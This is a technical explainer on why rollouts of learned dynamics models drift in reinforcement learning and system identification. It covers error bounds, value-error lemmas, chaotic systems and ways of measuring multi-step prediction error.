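# Compounding error in multi-step rollouts of learned dynamics models

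## What is a rollout of a learned dynamics model, and why does it drift?

A dynamics model is a function that takes the current state of a system and an action, and predicts the next state. Engineers can derive this function from the laws of physics or fit it to recordings of the system in motion, in which case it is a learned dynamics model. To predict more than one step ahead, they feed the model's prediction back in as the next input, and repeat. This chain of predictions is a rollout, and the number of steps in it is its horizon. Rollouts of learned models often drift away from what the real system does, sometimes until they are useless. This is usually called compounding error. The error grows because each prediction after the first starts from a state that is already wrong.

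Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a cart with a pole hinged on top, a standard test problem, four numbers are enough: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The action is a single number, the push on the cart. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) uses both the cart and a simulated quadrotor, which has nine state numbers and four action numbers. The reward scores each step. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the aim is to find one that collects as much reward as possible over time.

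*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the standard distinction between model-free methods, which look for a good policy purely by trial and error, and model-based methods, which also use a model of the environment. Running trials in a model takes only computation and avoids the delays and hardware damage of trials on a real robot.

A planner can roll out many candidate action sequences and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. Model predictive control repeats this at every step. Other methods use rollouts to estimate how much reward will follow from a given state, or to train a policy on predicted trajectories instead of real ones. World models, which are dynamics models of a whole environment, are used in the same ways and often work on camera images or a compressed version of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces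 the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which combined real experience, model learning and planning in one loop. The paper lists compounding prediction errors among the challenges that remain open in the field.

### From a recording to a rollout

Suppose someone has recorded a trajectory: state $s_0$, action $a_0$, state $s_1$, action $a_1$, and so on up to $s_T$. The usual procedure cuts it into $T$ separate examples. Each has a state and an action as its input, $(s_t, a_t)$, and the next recorded state $s_{t+1}$ as its target. Training then looks for the function $\hat f$ with the smallest total one-step error:

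$$\min_{\hat f} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\hat f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\|^2$$

The order of the examples no longer matters. This is ordinary supervised learning, and its great convenience is that any regression method will do. Venkatraman (2017), in *Training Strategies for Time Series*, a doctoral thesis on this problem, lists published dynamics models built with linear least squares, neural networks, support vector regression and Gaussian processes, among others. For a linear model the best fit even has a closed formula. (Many implementations predict the change $s_{t+1} - s_t$ instead of the next state itself, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

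In use, the same function runs like this:

$$\hat s_1 = \hat f(s_0, a_0), \qquad \hat s_2 = \hat f(\hat s_1, a_1), \qquad \hat s_3 = \hat f(\hat s_2, a_2), \quad \ldots$$

In a rollout, only $s_0$ is a real state, and every later input is the model's own prediction. During training, each prediction started from a recorded state, however bad the previous prediction had been. Sequence-model researchers call this kind of training teacher forcing.

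### The mismatch between training and use

To see what the switch of inputs does, write $f$ for the true dynamics and compare the rollout with the real trajectory under the same actions. The error after $k+1$ steps splits exactly into two parts:

$$\hat s_{k+1} - s_{k+1} = \underbrace{\hat f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(\hat s_k, a_k)}_{\text{fresh error}} + \underbrace{f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)}_{\text{carried error}}$$

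The carried error is the error already in the predicted state, propagated one step by the true dynamics. It would remain even if the model made no new error at step $k$, because the model would still be predicting from the wrong state. Whether the carried error grows or shrinks depends on how strongly the system amplifies small differences between states.

The fresh error is a new one-step mistake. Training made this error small at recorded states, but the rollout incurs it at $\hat s_k$, which is not a recorded state and may be unlike any of them. The fresh error can therefore grow as the rollout moves away from the recorded states, which pushes the rollout further away. In Venkatraman's statistical terms, supervised learning assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as inputs in training, and the model's own errors break that assumption. *SkyJEPA* (2026), on quadrotor control,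 still attributes compounding to evaluating the model at each step on a state shifted by all the error so far.

Formal guarantees tend to assume that the model stays accurate at the states its rollouts visit. A proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, assumes that the one-step error is below some fixed $\epsilon$ at every such state. This assumption is reasonable for proving a theorem, but low error on recorded data doesn't show that it holds.

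### The pendulum that leaves its circle

The formula above also requires that $f(\hat s_k, a_k)$ exists, meaning that the real system would do something definite if placed in the predicted state. Venkatraman gives a pendulum on a string of length 1 as an example where this can fail. The weight's horizontal and vertical coordinates always lie on a circle of radius 1, as does every recorded state, so $f$ is undefined for a predicted state off the circle.

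Nothing in a model fitted to these recordings enforces the string's fixed length. Suppose the weight is really at (0.6, 0.8), on the circle, and the model predicts (0.6, 0.9). The one-step error is small, but the predicted point is about 1.08 from the pivot, so the string would have to be 8% longer to reach it. The next step of the rollout starts from that point. The model will still return a prediction, since a regression function returns a number for any input, but no data constrained that prediction. More recordings can't supply the missing data, because the weight can't pass through that point in any experiment.

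If we described the pendulum by its angle instead, every prediction would lie on the circle. For most systems, as Venkatraman notes, we don't have such a description, and the possible states form a thin, unknown subset of all the lists of numbers (or images) that a model can output.

### The parallel with behavioural cloning

Robots trained from demonstrations can fail in a very similar way. Imitation learning replaces the reward with examples from an expert, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, records what the expert did in each situation and fits a policy that maps situations to actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a limitation common to all variants of imitation learning. The demonstrations cover the states the expert reached, but not the ones the policy's own errors lead to.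 A slightly misaligned grasp can give the robot a view that no demonstration contains, so a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success at the task.

One-step model learning is similar enough in structure to behavioural cloning that theorems carry over. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) treats the environment as a second agent and one-step training as behavioural cloning of that agent. The model takes the role of the policy, the next state is its action, and the recorded trajectory serves as the expert. Venkatraman uses the same reduction, in which the "world" around the policy only feeds the model's output back as its next input.

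Errors in a rollout can be worse than a cloned driving policy's mistakes in one respect, because they can lead to physically impossible states. A policy's mistake may put a real car in an unfamiliar state, but that state is still physically possible. In a rollout, the model generates each next state itself, and nothing outside the model keeps that state possible.

The more important difference is in how the error can be corrected. In imitation learning, the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm runs the learned policy, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert for the right action in each. This reduces compounding error but, as Xu and colleagues point out, requires extra queries to the expert. A human driver shown a car halfway onto the verge can say which way to steer. The equivalent for a dynamics model would be to put the physical system in the predicted state and observe what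 happens next. This can be expensive or dangerous, as with Venkatraman's example of an upside-down helicopter, and for the pendulum it is impossible. Hallucinated replay and Data as Demonstrator, two of the main remedies, therefore take their corrections from recorded data, while multi-step losses and direct multi-step predictors change what the model learns to predict.

### Where the one-step error comes from

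Error can compound in a rollout only if the model makes some error to begin with, and in practice it always does. Part of this error comes from the model class, the set of functions that the learner can produce. If none of them matches the real system, the class is misspecified and no amount of data will bring the error to zero. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) consider misspecification often unavoidable for nonlinear systems and warn that the resulting error can easily outweigh the noise.

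Scarce data is the more familiar cause. A few points determine a linear relation everywhere, but samples of a complicated nonlinear one give no information about its shape outside the region they cover. Schoukens and Ljung advise never extrapolating unless physical insight supports it. This advice is hard to follow in a rollout, which extrapolates once it leaves the recorded states.

Some rollout error comes from noise rather than from a flaw in the model. A gust of wind that hits a drone changes the drone's path from then on, and a model with no way to know of the gust could not have predicted the change. For linear systems with a fully visible state, *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the expected squared multi-step error into two terms. One comes from mis-estimating the model and shrinks with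 more data, while the other comes from noise and would remain even if the model were exactly right. So error in a rollout is not by itself evidence that model error is compounding.

Finally, the recorded numbers may leave out part of the state. A photograph of a robot arm shows its position but not its velocity, so two identical photographs can be followed by quite different ones, and no function of a single photograph can predict both correctly. Somalwar and colleagues treat this as a form of misspecification, in which the model wrongly assumes that the future depends only on the current observation.

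### Forecasters and control engineers got there first

The same problem arises outside reinforcement learning. An economist who wants to forecast unemployment six months ahead can fit a one-month model and apply it six times, or fit a separate model that predicts the value in six months directly from today's data. The first is called an iterated forecast and the second a direct forecast. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, trace direct forecasting to Cox in 1961 and Klein in 1968. The choice trades bias against variance. Iteration uses the data more efficiently, but if the one-month model is misspecified, the bias enters every later step. Since simple models of an economy are surely misspecified, theorists tended to prefer direct forecasts.

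Marcellino and colleagues, however, found that iterated forecasts were typically more accurate than direct ones, by modest margins, on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They tested horizons from 3 to 24 months, and the relative advantage of iterated forecasts increased with the horizon. For wages, prices and money, direct forecasts beat iterated ones from models that used only a few past months, but not iterated ones from models that used more. So feeding predictions back into a model does not by itself ruin a forecast, and a better one-step model can be enough to remove the advantage of direct forecasting. It is less clear how far this applies to robots, because the models were linear and the economists had first transformed the series to be roughly stationary.

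*Forecasting* (2020), a large review, notes that iterating a nonlinear model also biases its forecasts, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose the next value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and the value after that is its square. The best single prediction of the next value is the average, 1, and squaring it gives a two-step forecast of 1. But the true average of the squares is 1.25. Even though the squaring rule is exactly right, the forecast is off because it was computed from a single average instead of the spread of possible values.

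Control engineers encountered the problem in system identification, the practice of fitting models to measured inputs and outputs, which dates from the late 1950s. They distinguish prediction error, where the model is given the measured output at every step, from simulation error, where it uses its own past outputs. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) illustrates the difference with a single time step. To compute the output at time 10, one can use either the measured output at time 9 or the model's own output at time 9, which was computed from its output at time 8, and so on back to the start. The two results differ, and the second is a far more informative test of the model. If the model is unstable, its simulated output will diverge to infinity, but its one-step predictions may still look accurate, especially when the measurements are close together in time.

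Schoukens and Ljung point out that with fast enough sampling, even a very simple linear model can often predict one step ahead well. This is because very little changes between one sample and the next. Good nonlinear simulation is much harder. Fitting a model to minimise simulation error directly is an old idea, but it turns an easy optimisation problem into a difficult one. *Machine Learning and System Identification for Estimation in Physical Systems* (2019) observes that the same difficulties have resurfaced with deep learning.

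*Distributed Identification of Contracting and/or Monotone Network Dynamics* (2021) notes that a small one-step error implies a small simulation error if the model is contracting, meaning roughly that trajectories from different starting points converge under the same inputs. Without contraction or a similar property, a model can have a small one-step error and still be very wrong in simulation.

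## How fast can the error grow?

We need two numbers to put an upper bound on the fresh and carried error. One is $\epsilon$, the largest fresh error the model makes in any single step. The other is the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. If $L = 1.1$, two states 0.10 apart can be at most 0.11 apart after one step.

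Write $E_k = \|\hat s_k - s_k\|$ for the multi-step error after $k$ steps. The carried error is then at most $L E_k$ and the fresh error at most $\epsilon$, so

$$E_{k+1} \le L E_k + \epsilon.$$

The rollout starts from a real state, which makes $E_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality again and again gives

$$E_1 \le \epsilon, \qquad E_2 \le L\epsilon + \epsilon, \qquad E_3 \le L^2\epsilon + L\epsilon + \epsilon,$$

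and after $T$ steps

$$E_T \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

Each term in the sum comes from the mistake made at one step. The dynamics have had $T-1$ steps to stretch the first mistake and none to stretch the last. The sum in brackets equals $(L^T - 1)/(L - 1)$ when $L \neq 1$.

With a one-step error of $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound comes to:

| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
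|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | about 1,400 |

When $L < 1$, old errors shrink at each step, and the total error never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-L)$, which is 0.1 here. Venkatraman gives the order of this limit as $L\epsilon$, which is too small. The error grows linearly when $L = 1$ and exponentially when $L > 1$.

The regime also determines how much a better model helps. Suppose a planner can tolerate an error of 0.5. At $L = 1$, halving the one-step error doubles the usable horizon from 50 steps to 100. At $L = 1.1$, it extends the horizon only from 18 steps to 25.

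If the starting state is itself an estimate, its error can also grow by a factor of $L$ at each step. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) includes this as an extra term, $L^T E_0$. With $L = 1.1$, a starting error of 0.01 can by itself grow to 1.17 after 50 steps.

Fitted models can be very close to the boundary between shrinking and growing errors. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model to recordings of a slot car on a racetrack. Its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the model multiplies an error in one particular direction at each step, was 1.0122. Such an error grows by just over 1% per step, or about 38-fold in 300 steps. Bhand and Joshi used neural networks to roll out pairs of states for 20 steps and measured how much the distance between the states grew. For networks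 trained without any multi-step loss, 95% of pairs stayed below a growth factor of about 2.5 for a pendulum and 3.0 for the cart and pole, or roughly 5% per step. This is only an estimate from randomly chosen pairs, and states that start very close together could separate faster.

Making the model very stable is not an obvious solution to error growth. Venkatraman observes that the predictions of a strongly contracting model settle towards an average and stop changing, which is wrong for most systems of interest. The better model is often near the limit of stability, where fitting errors can easily make it unstable.

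### Two ways to split the same error

The derivation above compared the model with the real system at the *predicted* state. We can equally well compare them at the *real* state. Leaving out the action for brevity:

$$\hat f(\hat s_k) - f(s_k) = \big[\hat f(\hat s_k) - \hat f(s_k)\big] + \big[\hat f(s_k) - f(s_k)\big]$$

Now the first bracket is the old error after a pass through the model, and the second is the model's one-step error at a real state. The recursion has the same shape as before, but both numbers in it have changed meaning:

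$$\text{comparison at predicted states:}\quad E_{k+1} \le L_{f}\,E_k + \epsilon_{\text{visited}}$$
$$\text{comparison at real states:}\quad E_{k+1} \le L_{\hat f}\,E_k + \epsilon_{\text{real}}$$

Here $L_f$ is the true system's constant and $L_{\hat f}$ is the model's. The proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* compares the system and the model at predicted states. The paper's main text attributes the constant to the "dynamics model", which makes the two versions easy to confuse. Venkatraman compares the system and the model at real states, as do two papers on planning with latent world models, *ATLAS* (2026) and *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026).

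Held-out data is enough to compute $\epsilon_{\text{real}}$ but not $\epsilon_{\text{visited}}$. It contains real states, the actions taken in them and the states that followed. Computing $\epsilon_{\text{visited}}$ requires the real system's response at each predicted state, which is usually available only in a simulator that accepts arbitrary states.

The measurable version of the bound still requires the largest error along the trajectory, whereas a test set usually gives an average. It also requires that error under the actions the planner is considering, which may lead to real states that nobody has recorded. In *ATLAS*, the error limit must hold for every candidate action sequence the planner compares. $L_{\hat f}$ is a property of the learned model, which we have, but it must hold for predicted states as well as real ones. If the model behaves erratically away from its data, $L_{\hat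 f}$ is large even when the test error is low.

### A model can amplify errors that the world does not

Rollout error can grow even when the real system does not amplify errors. For example, a system whose state never changes has $f(s) = s$ and a Lipschitz constant of 1. If every recorded state is $s = 1$, the fitted model could be $\hat f(s) = 1.1s - 0.09$, which predicts 1.01 at that state, an error of 0.01. In a rollout from $s = 1$, the error follows the recursion $E_{k+1} = 1.1E_k + 0.01$ and reaches 11.6 after 50 steps.

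What went wrong is that the one-step error depends on the input. It is 0.01 at the recorded state but grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance from it. More generally, if the one-step error can rise by at most $D$ per unit of distance from the real trajectory, then

$$E_{k+1} \le (L_f + D)\,E_k + \epsilon_{\text{real}}.$$

This separates three effects that people tend to group together as "compounding error". $\epsilon_{\text{real}}$ is the new error on familiar inputs, which more data or a better model class can reduce. $L_f$ is the amplification by the real system, which no training method can remove because even a perfect model has to reproduce it. $D$ is the extra one-step error on unfamiliar inputs. It has exactly the same effect as additional amplification, but it is a defect of the model, which training on self-generated inputs is meant to reduce.

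A multi-step error curve alone isn't enough to identify which of the three causes is responsible. Exponential growth may mean that the system is unstable, or that the system is stable but the model extrapolates badly.

### Why the bound usually overshoots

The error can equal the bound at every horizon. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove this in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* with the system $f(s) = Ks$ and the model $\hat f(s) = Ks + \Delta$, which makes the same mistake $\Delta$ at every step. The example shows that reaching the bound requires the dynamics to multiply existing error by the same factor everywhere and each new error to be in the same direction.

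Most rollouts don't meet these conditions. If the fresh errors are independent and as often positive as negative, they partly cancel. At $L = 1$, fifty such errors with a typical size of 0.01 add up to about 0.07 rather than 0.5. Physical limits can also bound the error. If the model's predictions stay on a two-metre track, a cart on that track can't be 11.6 metres from its predicted position.

The bound is often loose mainly because $L$ is a worst case over all states and all directions of error. Consider a puck that slides without friction. Its state is a position and a velocity, and at each step the velocity is added to the position. One step can multiply the Euclidean distance between two states by up to 1.618, so $L$ is 1.618. Suppose the model adds 0.01 too much to the velocity at each step. After 50 steps, the bound on the error is about 455 million, but the position is wrong by only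 0.01 × (0 + 1 + ... + 49), or about 12.

Measuring distance differently fixes most of this. If a unit of velocity error counts 50 times as much as a unit of position error, the stretch per step falls to 1.02 and the bound on the same rollout falls to 42, even though the puck and the model haven't changed. So a Lipschitz constant means little without its units and measure of distance, and comparing the constants of models with different time steps also means little.

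A bound can overestimate error growth by even more for neural networks. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models whose states are graphs, such as networks of software tools that call one another. They estimated amplification factors from 8.7 to 224.9 per step, depending on the shape of the graph. Even 8.7 would permit growth by a factor of about $10^{29}$ over 32 steps, but the median squared error barely grew and was at most 0.0005 after 32 steps for every shape. Some rollouts diverged in all three repetitions at a factor of 24.3, but none did at 224.9, the highest estimate. The mismatch is partly due to the estimate, which uses the raw table of connections, whereas the paper's representative model rescales that table first.

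I would therefore read the recursion as an explanation of how errors can grow, not as a forecast of how much they will, because a rollout can be usable even when the bound is huge. In the rare case where $L$ is below 1, the recursion also guarantees that the error stays bounded.

### Models that predict probabilities

Many models output a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state, so the bound needs a distance between distributions. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other.

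A simple example shows why one might measure model error with the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the real system moves a point left or right by 1, with equal chances, and the model moves it by 1.01. The Wasserstein distance between the two predictions is 0.01, which matches the intuition that the model is nearly right. Total variation, which measures how much probability the model puts in the wrong place, is at its maximum of 1 because the two distributions share no point. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite for the same reason.

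To define the stretch of a random system, Asadi and colleagues write it as a lottery over deterministic functions. In a grid world where the action "up" works 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise, the functions are "move up", "move left" and "move right", with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The constant of the whole model, $K_{\hat f}$, is the largest Lipschitz constant among its functions. For a fixed sequence of actions, the Wasserstein distance $\delta(n)$ between the predicted and real distributions after $n$ steps then satisfies

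$$\delta(n) \le \Delta \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \bar K^{\,i}, \qquad \bar K = \min(K_{\hat f}, K_f),$$

where $\Delta$ limits the one-step error and $K_f$ is the constant of the real system.

This is the earlier bound with the smaller of the two constants, but $\Delta$ must now limit the error at *every* state and action, including states that only the model would reach. In the motionless system above, $\bar K$ is 1, but $\Delta$ must cover the model's error far from the recorded state, so it is much larger than 0.01.

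The theorem suggests limiting the model's Lipschitz constant during training. Asadi and colleagues did this for cart-pole and a pendulum by capping the network's weights, then trained policies inside the models. An intermediate cap gave the best policies on the real task. This fits the theory, since a loose cap lets the model amplify errors, while a tight one prevents it from fitting dynamics that push nearby states apart.

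### From wrong states to wrong values

In planning, an error in the predicted state matters only to the extent that it changes the predicted future reward. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

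A wrong value has two sources. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) names them response error, where the simulator gives the wrong reward for the right states, and state-displacement error, where it is in the wrong states to begin with. Both appear in the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

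$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the true value, $\hat V$ is the value in the model, and $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward. The term $\epsilon_T$ is the largest total absolute difference between the real and modelled probabilities of the next state, so the model misplaces at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability in one step.

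The second term contains a square because the model can send more probability to the wrong state at each step of the effective horizon, and this misplaced probability can lose up to a full effective horizon of reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, misplacing half a percent of the probability per step ($\epsilon_T = 0.01$) allows a value error of 49.5, when the largest possible value is 100.

At $\epsilon_T = 0.04$ the formula gives 198, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step even after all of it is already in the wrong place. They track the part on which the model and reality still agree instead. If $m = \epsilon_T/2$ is the largest share of probability misplaced in one step, at least a fraction $1 - m$ of that agreement survives each step, which leads to

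$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma m}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma m)}.$$

This lowers the two figures to 33 and 66. No better bound is possible from the same assumptions, because a two-state example attains it exactly. In that example, the true system stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, but the model moves from it with probability $m$ per step to a state with no reward. For very small errors the new bound agrees with the old one, so the squared horizon is not an artefact of the proof. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from the loss the model is trained to minimise.

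Errors don't grow exponentially in these formulas because distance here is the total difference between two distributions' probabilities. Applying the same transition rule to both distributions can never increase that difference. Every system therefore has a constant of at most 1 in this measure, so errors from successive steps at worst add up.

But $\epsilon_T$ is then very hard to make small, because a deterministic model that predicts 1.01 instead of 1 puts all its probability on the wrong value. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, offers this as one explanation for the poor reputation of learned models, even though in theory their errors accumulate no faster than those of many model-free methods. (Jiang calls the growth linear in the horizon because he measures it relative to the largest possible value, which itself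 grows with the horizon.) The theory requires a small error in probabilities, but practitioners usually minimise squared distance between states, which doesn't ensure it.

Squared distance is a reasonable target when the value function is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. Jiang gives linear control problems as an example. Squared distance is a poor target near a cliff edge, where states a centimetre apart can have very different values.

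For smooth rewards, Asadi and colleagues carry their own bound over to values. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, then

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma \bar K)},$$

provided that $\gamma\bar K$ is below 1, so that discounting shrinks distant errors faster than the dynamics enlarge them. At $\bar K = 1$ the squared horizon returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K_R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound is 99 at $\bar K = 1$ and about 9 at $\bar K = 0.9$. Above $\bar K = 1.0101$ there is no bound at all, and a constant equal to the slot-car model's eigenvalue of 1.0122 would already be too large.

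These results assume a fixed policy or fixed actions. A policy that reacts to the state changes the stretch, because two different states now also receive different actions. The error can then grow faster, or more slowly if the policy steers both states towards the same place. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound of almost the same form, with a constant for the model and policy combined. Lobel and Parr show that if the policy is chosen because it looks best in the model, its shortfall in the real system is at most the sum of two value errors, one for that policy and one for the policy that is actually best.

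### Chaotic systems

Exact long-range prediction of a chaotic system is hopeless even with a perfect model, because tiny differences grow exponentially on average. Asadi and colleagues cite the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who asked in 1972 whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The states of a chaotic system still stay within a limited region.

The rule $s_{k+1} = 4s_k(1-s_k)$, for numbers between 0 and 1, is a standard example. A small difference between two starting points doubles at each step on average. If the starting state is wrong by one millionth, the prediction is worthless after about 20 steps, and a starting state ten times as accurate buys only three or four more. (The Lipschitz constant here is 4, so the worst-case bound would give up after about 10 steps.)

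Over the long run, the sequence spends about 23% of its time between 0.6 and 0.9 from almost any starting point. A rollout from the slightly wrong starting state therefore has the same long-run share, even though its individual values soon bear no relation to the real ones. Similarly, a weather model can't predict the rain on a given day next year, but it may still get the average rainfall for that month right.

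A small one-step error doesn't guarantee correct statistics, however. If the 4 in the rule is replaced by 3.83, no single prediction is off by more than 0.043, but the model soon settles into a cycle of three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, and never again comes between 0.6 and 0.9. Late in a rollout, both this model and the perfect model started from a slightly wrong state are far from the real trajectory, so state error barely distinguishes them. Comparing how often each model visits each region shows the difference.

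## How is drift measured, and what do the measurements show?

The basic test of a dynamics model uses recorded trajectories held out from training. The tester starts the model from a real state in one recording, rolls it forward under the recorded actions, and compares each predicted state with the recorded one. Plotting the typical error across many recordings against the horizon gives an error curve. Lambert and colleagues plot the median over 100 test trajectories along with the 65th and 95th percentiles, since a model that is usually accurate may still produce some very inaccurate rollouts.

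The state variables need a common scale before their errors are combined. Otherwise an error of 10 degrees counts for more than an error of 1 metre because 10 is the larger number. Lambert and colleagues rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, divides the root-mean-square error by the variables' average standard deviation in the training data, so a value near 1 means that the errors are about as large as the robot's ordinary movements. At step 100, for example, Lambert and colleagues plot the error at that step alone, while Singh plots the average over all steps up to it, which is lower whenever the error is rising.

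### Comparing with trivial predictors

An error of 0.5 means little without something to compare it with. Singh rebuilt the dynamics model of the Robotic World Model, a recurrent network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. He trained one copy on one-step targets and another on its own rollouts, then rolled both out for 368 steps, or about 7 seconds. He also scored three predictors that need no model at all:

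| Predictor | Normalised error over 368 steps |
|---|---|
| Network trained on one-step targets | 3.8 |
| Hold the last known state | 1.1 |
| Repeat a seasonal pattern | 1.1 |
| Always predict the average training state | 0.94 |
| Network trained on its own rollouts | 0.54 |

The first network did four times worse than a constant prediction. On short test windows, it was slightly better than the second network at predicting one step ahead, though it did better on only six of ten recordings. Anyone choosing between the two by one-step error would probably have picked the wrong one.

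Long horizons also leave few independent test windows. Overlapping 400-step windows share many steps, so they aren't independent evidence. Singh's ten 20-second recordings yield only 20 separate windows of that length, and the table above uses four of them. The advantage of rollout training has more support than those four windows, because it held on all ten recordings when he kept each out of training in turn.

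Another problem is that some parts of a recording are easier to predict than others. Lambert and colleagues found that one-step error on their simulated robots fell during each recording as the controller steadied the robot. A rollout that begins at the start of such a recording reaches the easier part late, which can flatten its error curve. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by predicting the same recorded moment from one step before it, two steps before it and so on, so that only the horizon changes.

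### Comparing with real inputs

Comparing the rollout curve with a teacher-forced curve helps show why error grows. The teacher-forced curve uses the same model and recording, but the model receives the recorded state at every step instead of its own prediction. If only the rollout curve rises, the growth comes from feeding earlier errors back into the model. If the teacher-forced curve rises too, the later steps are harder to predict even from real states.

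*SkyJEPA*, the work on quadrotor control from June 2026, turns this comparison into a number. It defines the error at step $k$ as the root-mean-square difference over the $D$ state variables, and the compounding ratio as the rollout error divided by the teacher-forced error at the same step:

$$e_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\,\|\hat s_k - s_k\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_k = \frac{e_{k,\text{rollout}}}{e_{k,\text{teacher-forced}}}.$$

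A second measure, the error growth rate, is the expected increase in error from one rollout step to the next:

$$\mathrm{ER}_k = \mathbb{E}\,[\,e_k - e_{k-1}\,].$$

The paper compares two models of a quadrotor. One is a network that predicts the next state directly. The other, the paper's own model, predicts a compressed state and then decodes it into position, velocity and so on. Each step is 0.05 seconds.

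| | Direct network | SkyJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding ratio at step 60 | about 2.4 | about 1.4 |
| Error growth rate at step 30 | about 0.14 | about 0.06 |
| Error growth rate at step 60 | about 0.23 | about 0.11 |

The direct network had the lower ratio for roughly the first ten steps. Its ratio stayed below 1 until about step 12, meaning that the model was more accurate on its own predictions than on real inputs. The paper suggests that the predicted trajectory may be locally easier to predict than the real one, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from early values, when both errors are small.

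A less accurate model can have a lower ratio. A model with a teacher-forced error of 0.01 and a rollout error of 0.024 has a ratio of 2.4, while one with errors of 0.05 and 0.07 has a ratio of 1.4, yet both of the first model's errors are smaller. SkyJEPA, however, was also the more accurate model, with a mean position error of 1.43 metres against 8.80. Most of that gain came from its decoder, which has the equations of motion built in. With an ordinary decoder, the same compressed-state model had an error of 5.56 metres.

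The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If the direct network's error grows by at least 0.14 per step from step 30 to step 60, it is at least 4.2 by the end. A ratio of 2.4 then implies a teacher-forced error of about 1.75 or more, which is implausibly large for a twentieth of a second of flight. The paper's teacher-forced error may not be a plain one-step error, so comparing these ratios with ratios computed elsewhere would be unwise.

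### When the future is random

Distance to the recorded trajectory is a poor measure for a random system, because the recording contains only one of the possible futures. A perfect model can score worse than one that predicts something that never happens. Suppose a ball hits a peg and bounces 1 metre to the left or right with equal probability. A model that always predicts the middle, where the ball never goes, has an expected squared error of 1. A perfect simulation that picks a side at random is exactly right half the time and 2 metres off the other half, so its expected squared error is 2.

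The remedy is to sample many rollouts under the same recorded actions and treat them as a predicted distribution. *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (2021) does this and computes two numbers for each horizon $L$. The explained variance, R2($L$), measures precision. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, KS($L$), measures calibration, meaning whether outcomes occur as often as the model predicts. It is based on the share of sampled rollouts that lie below each recorded value. These shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is correct, and cluster near 0 and 1 if it is overconfident. KS($L$) is the largest departure from the even spread.

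*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same two metrics, R2 and calibration, for horizons of 1 to 20 steps. Neither is enough by itself. For example, a model that always predicts the full range of states in the data can be well calibrated but useless, and only R2 would show this.

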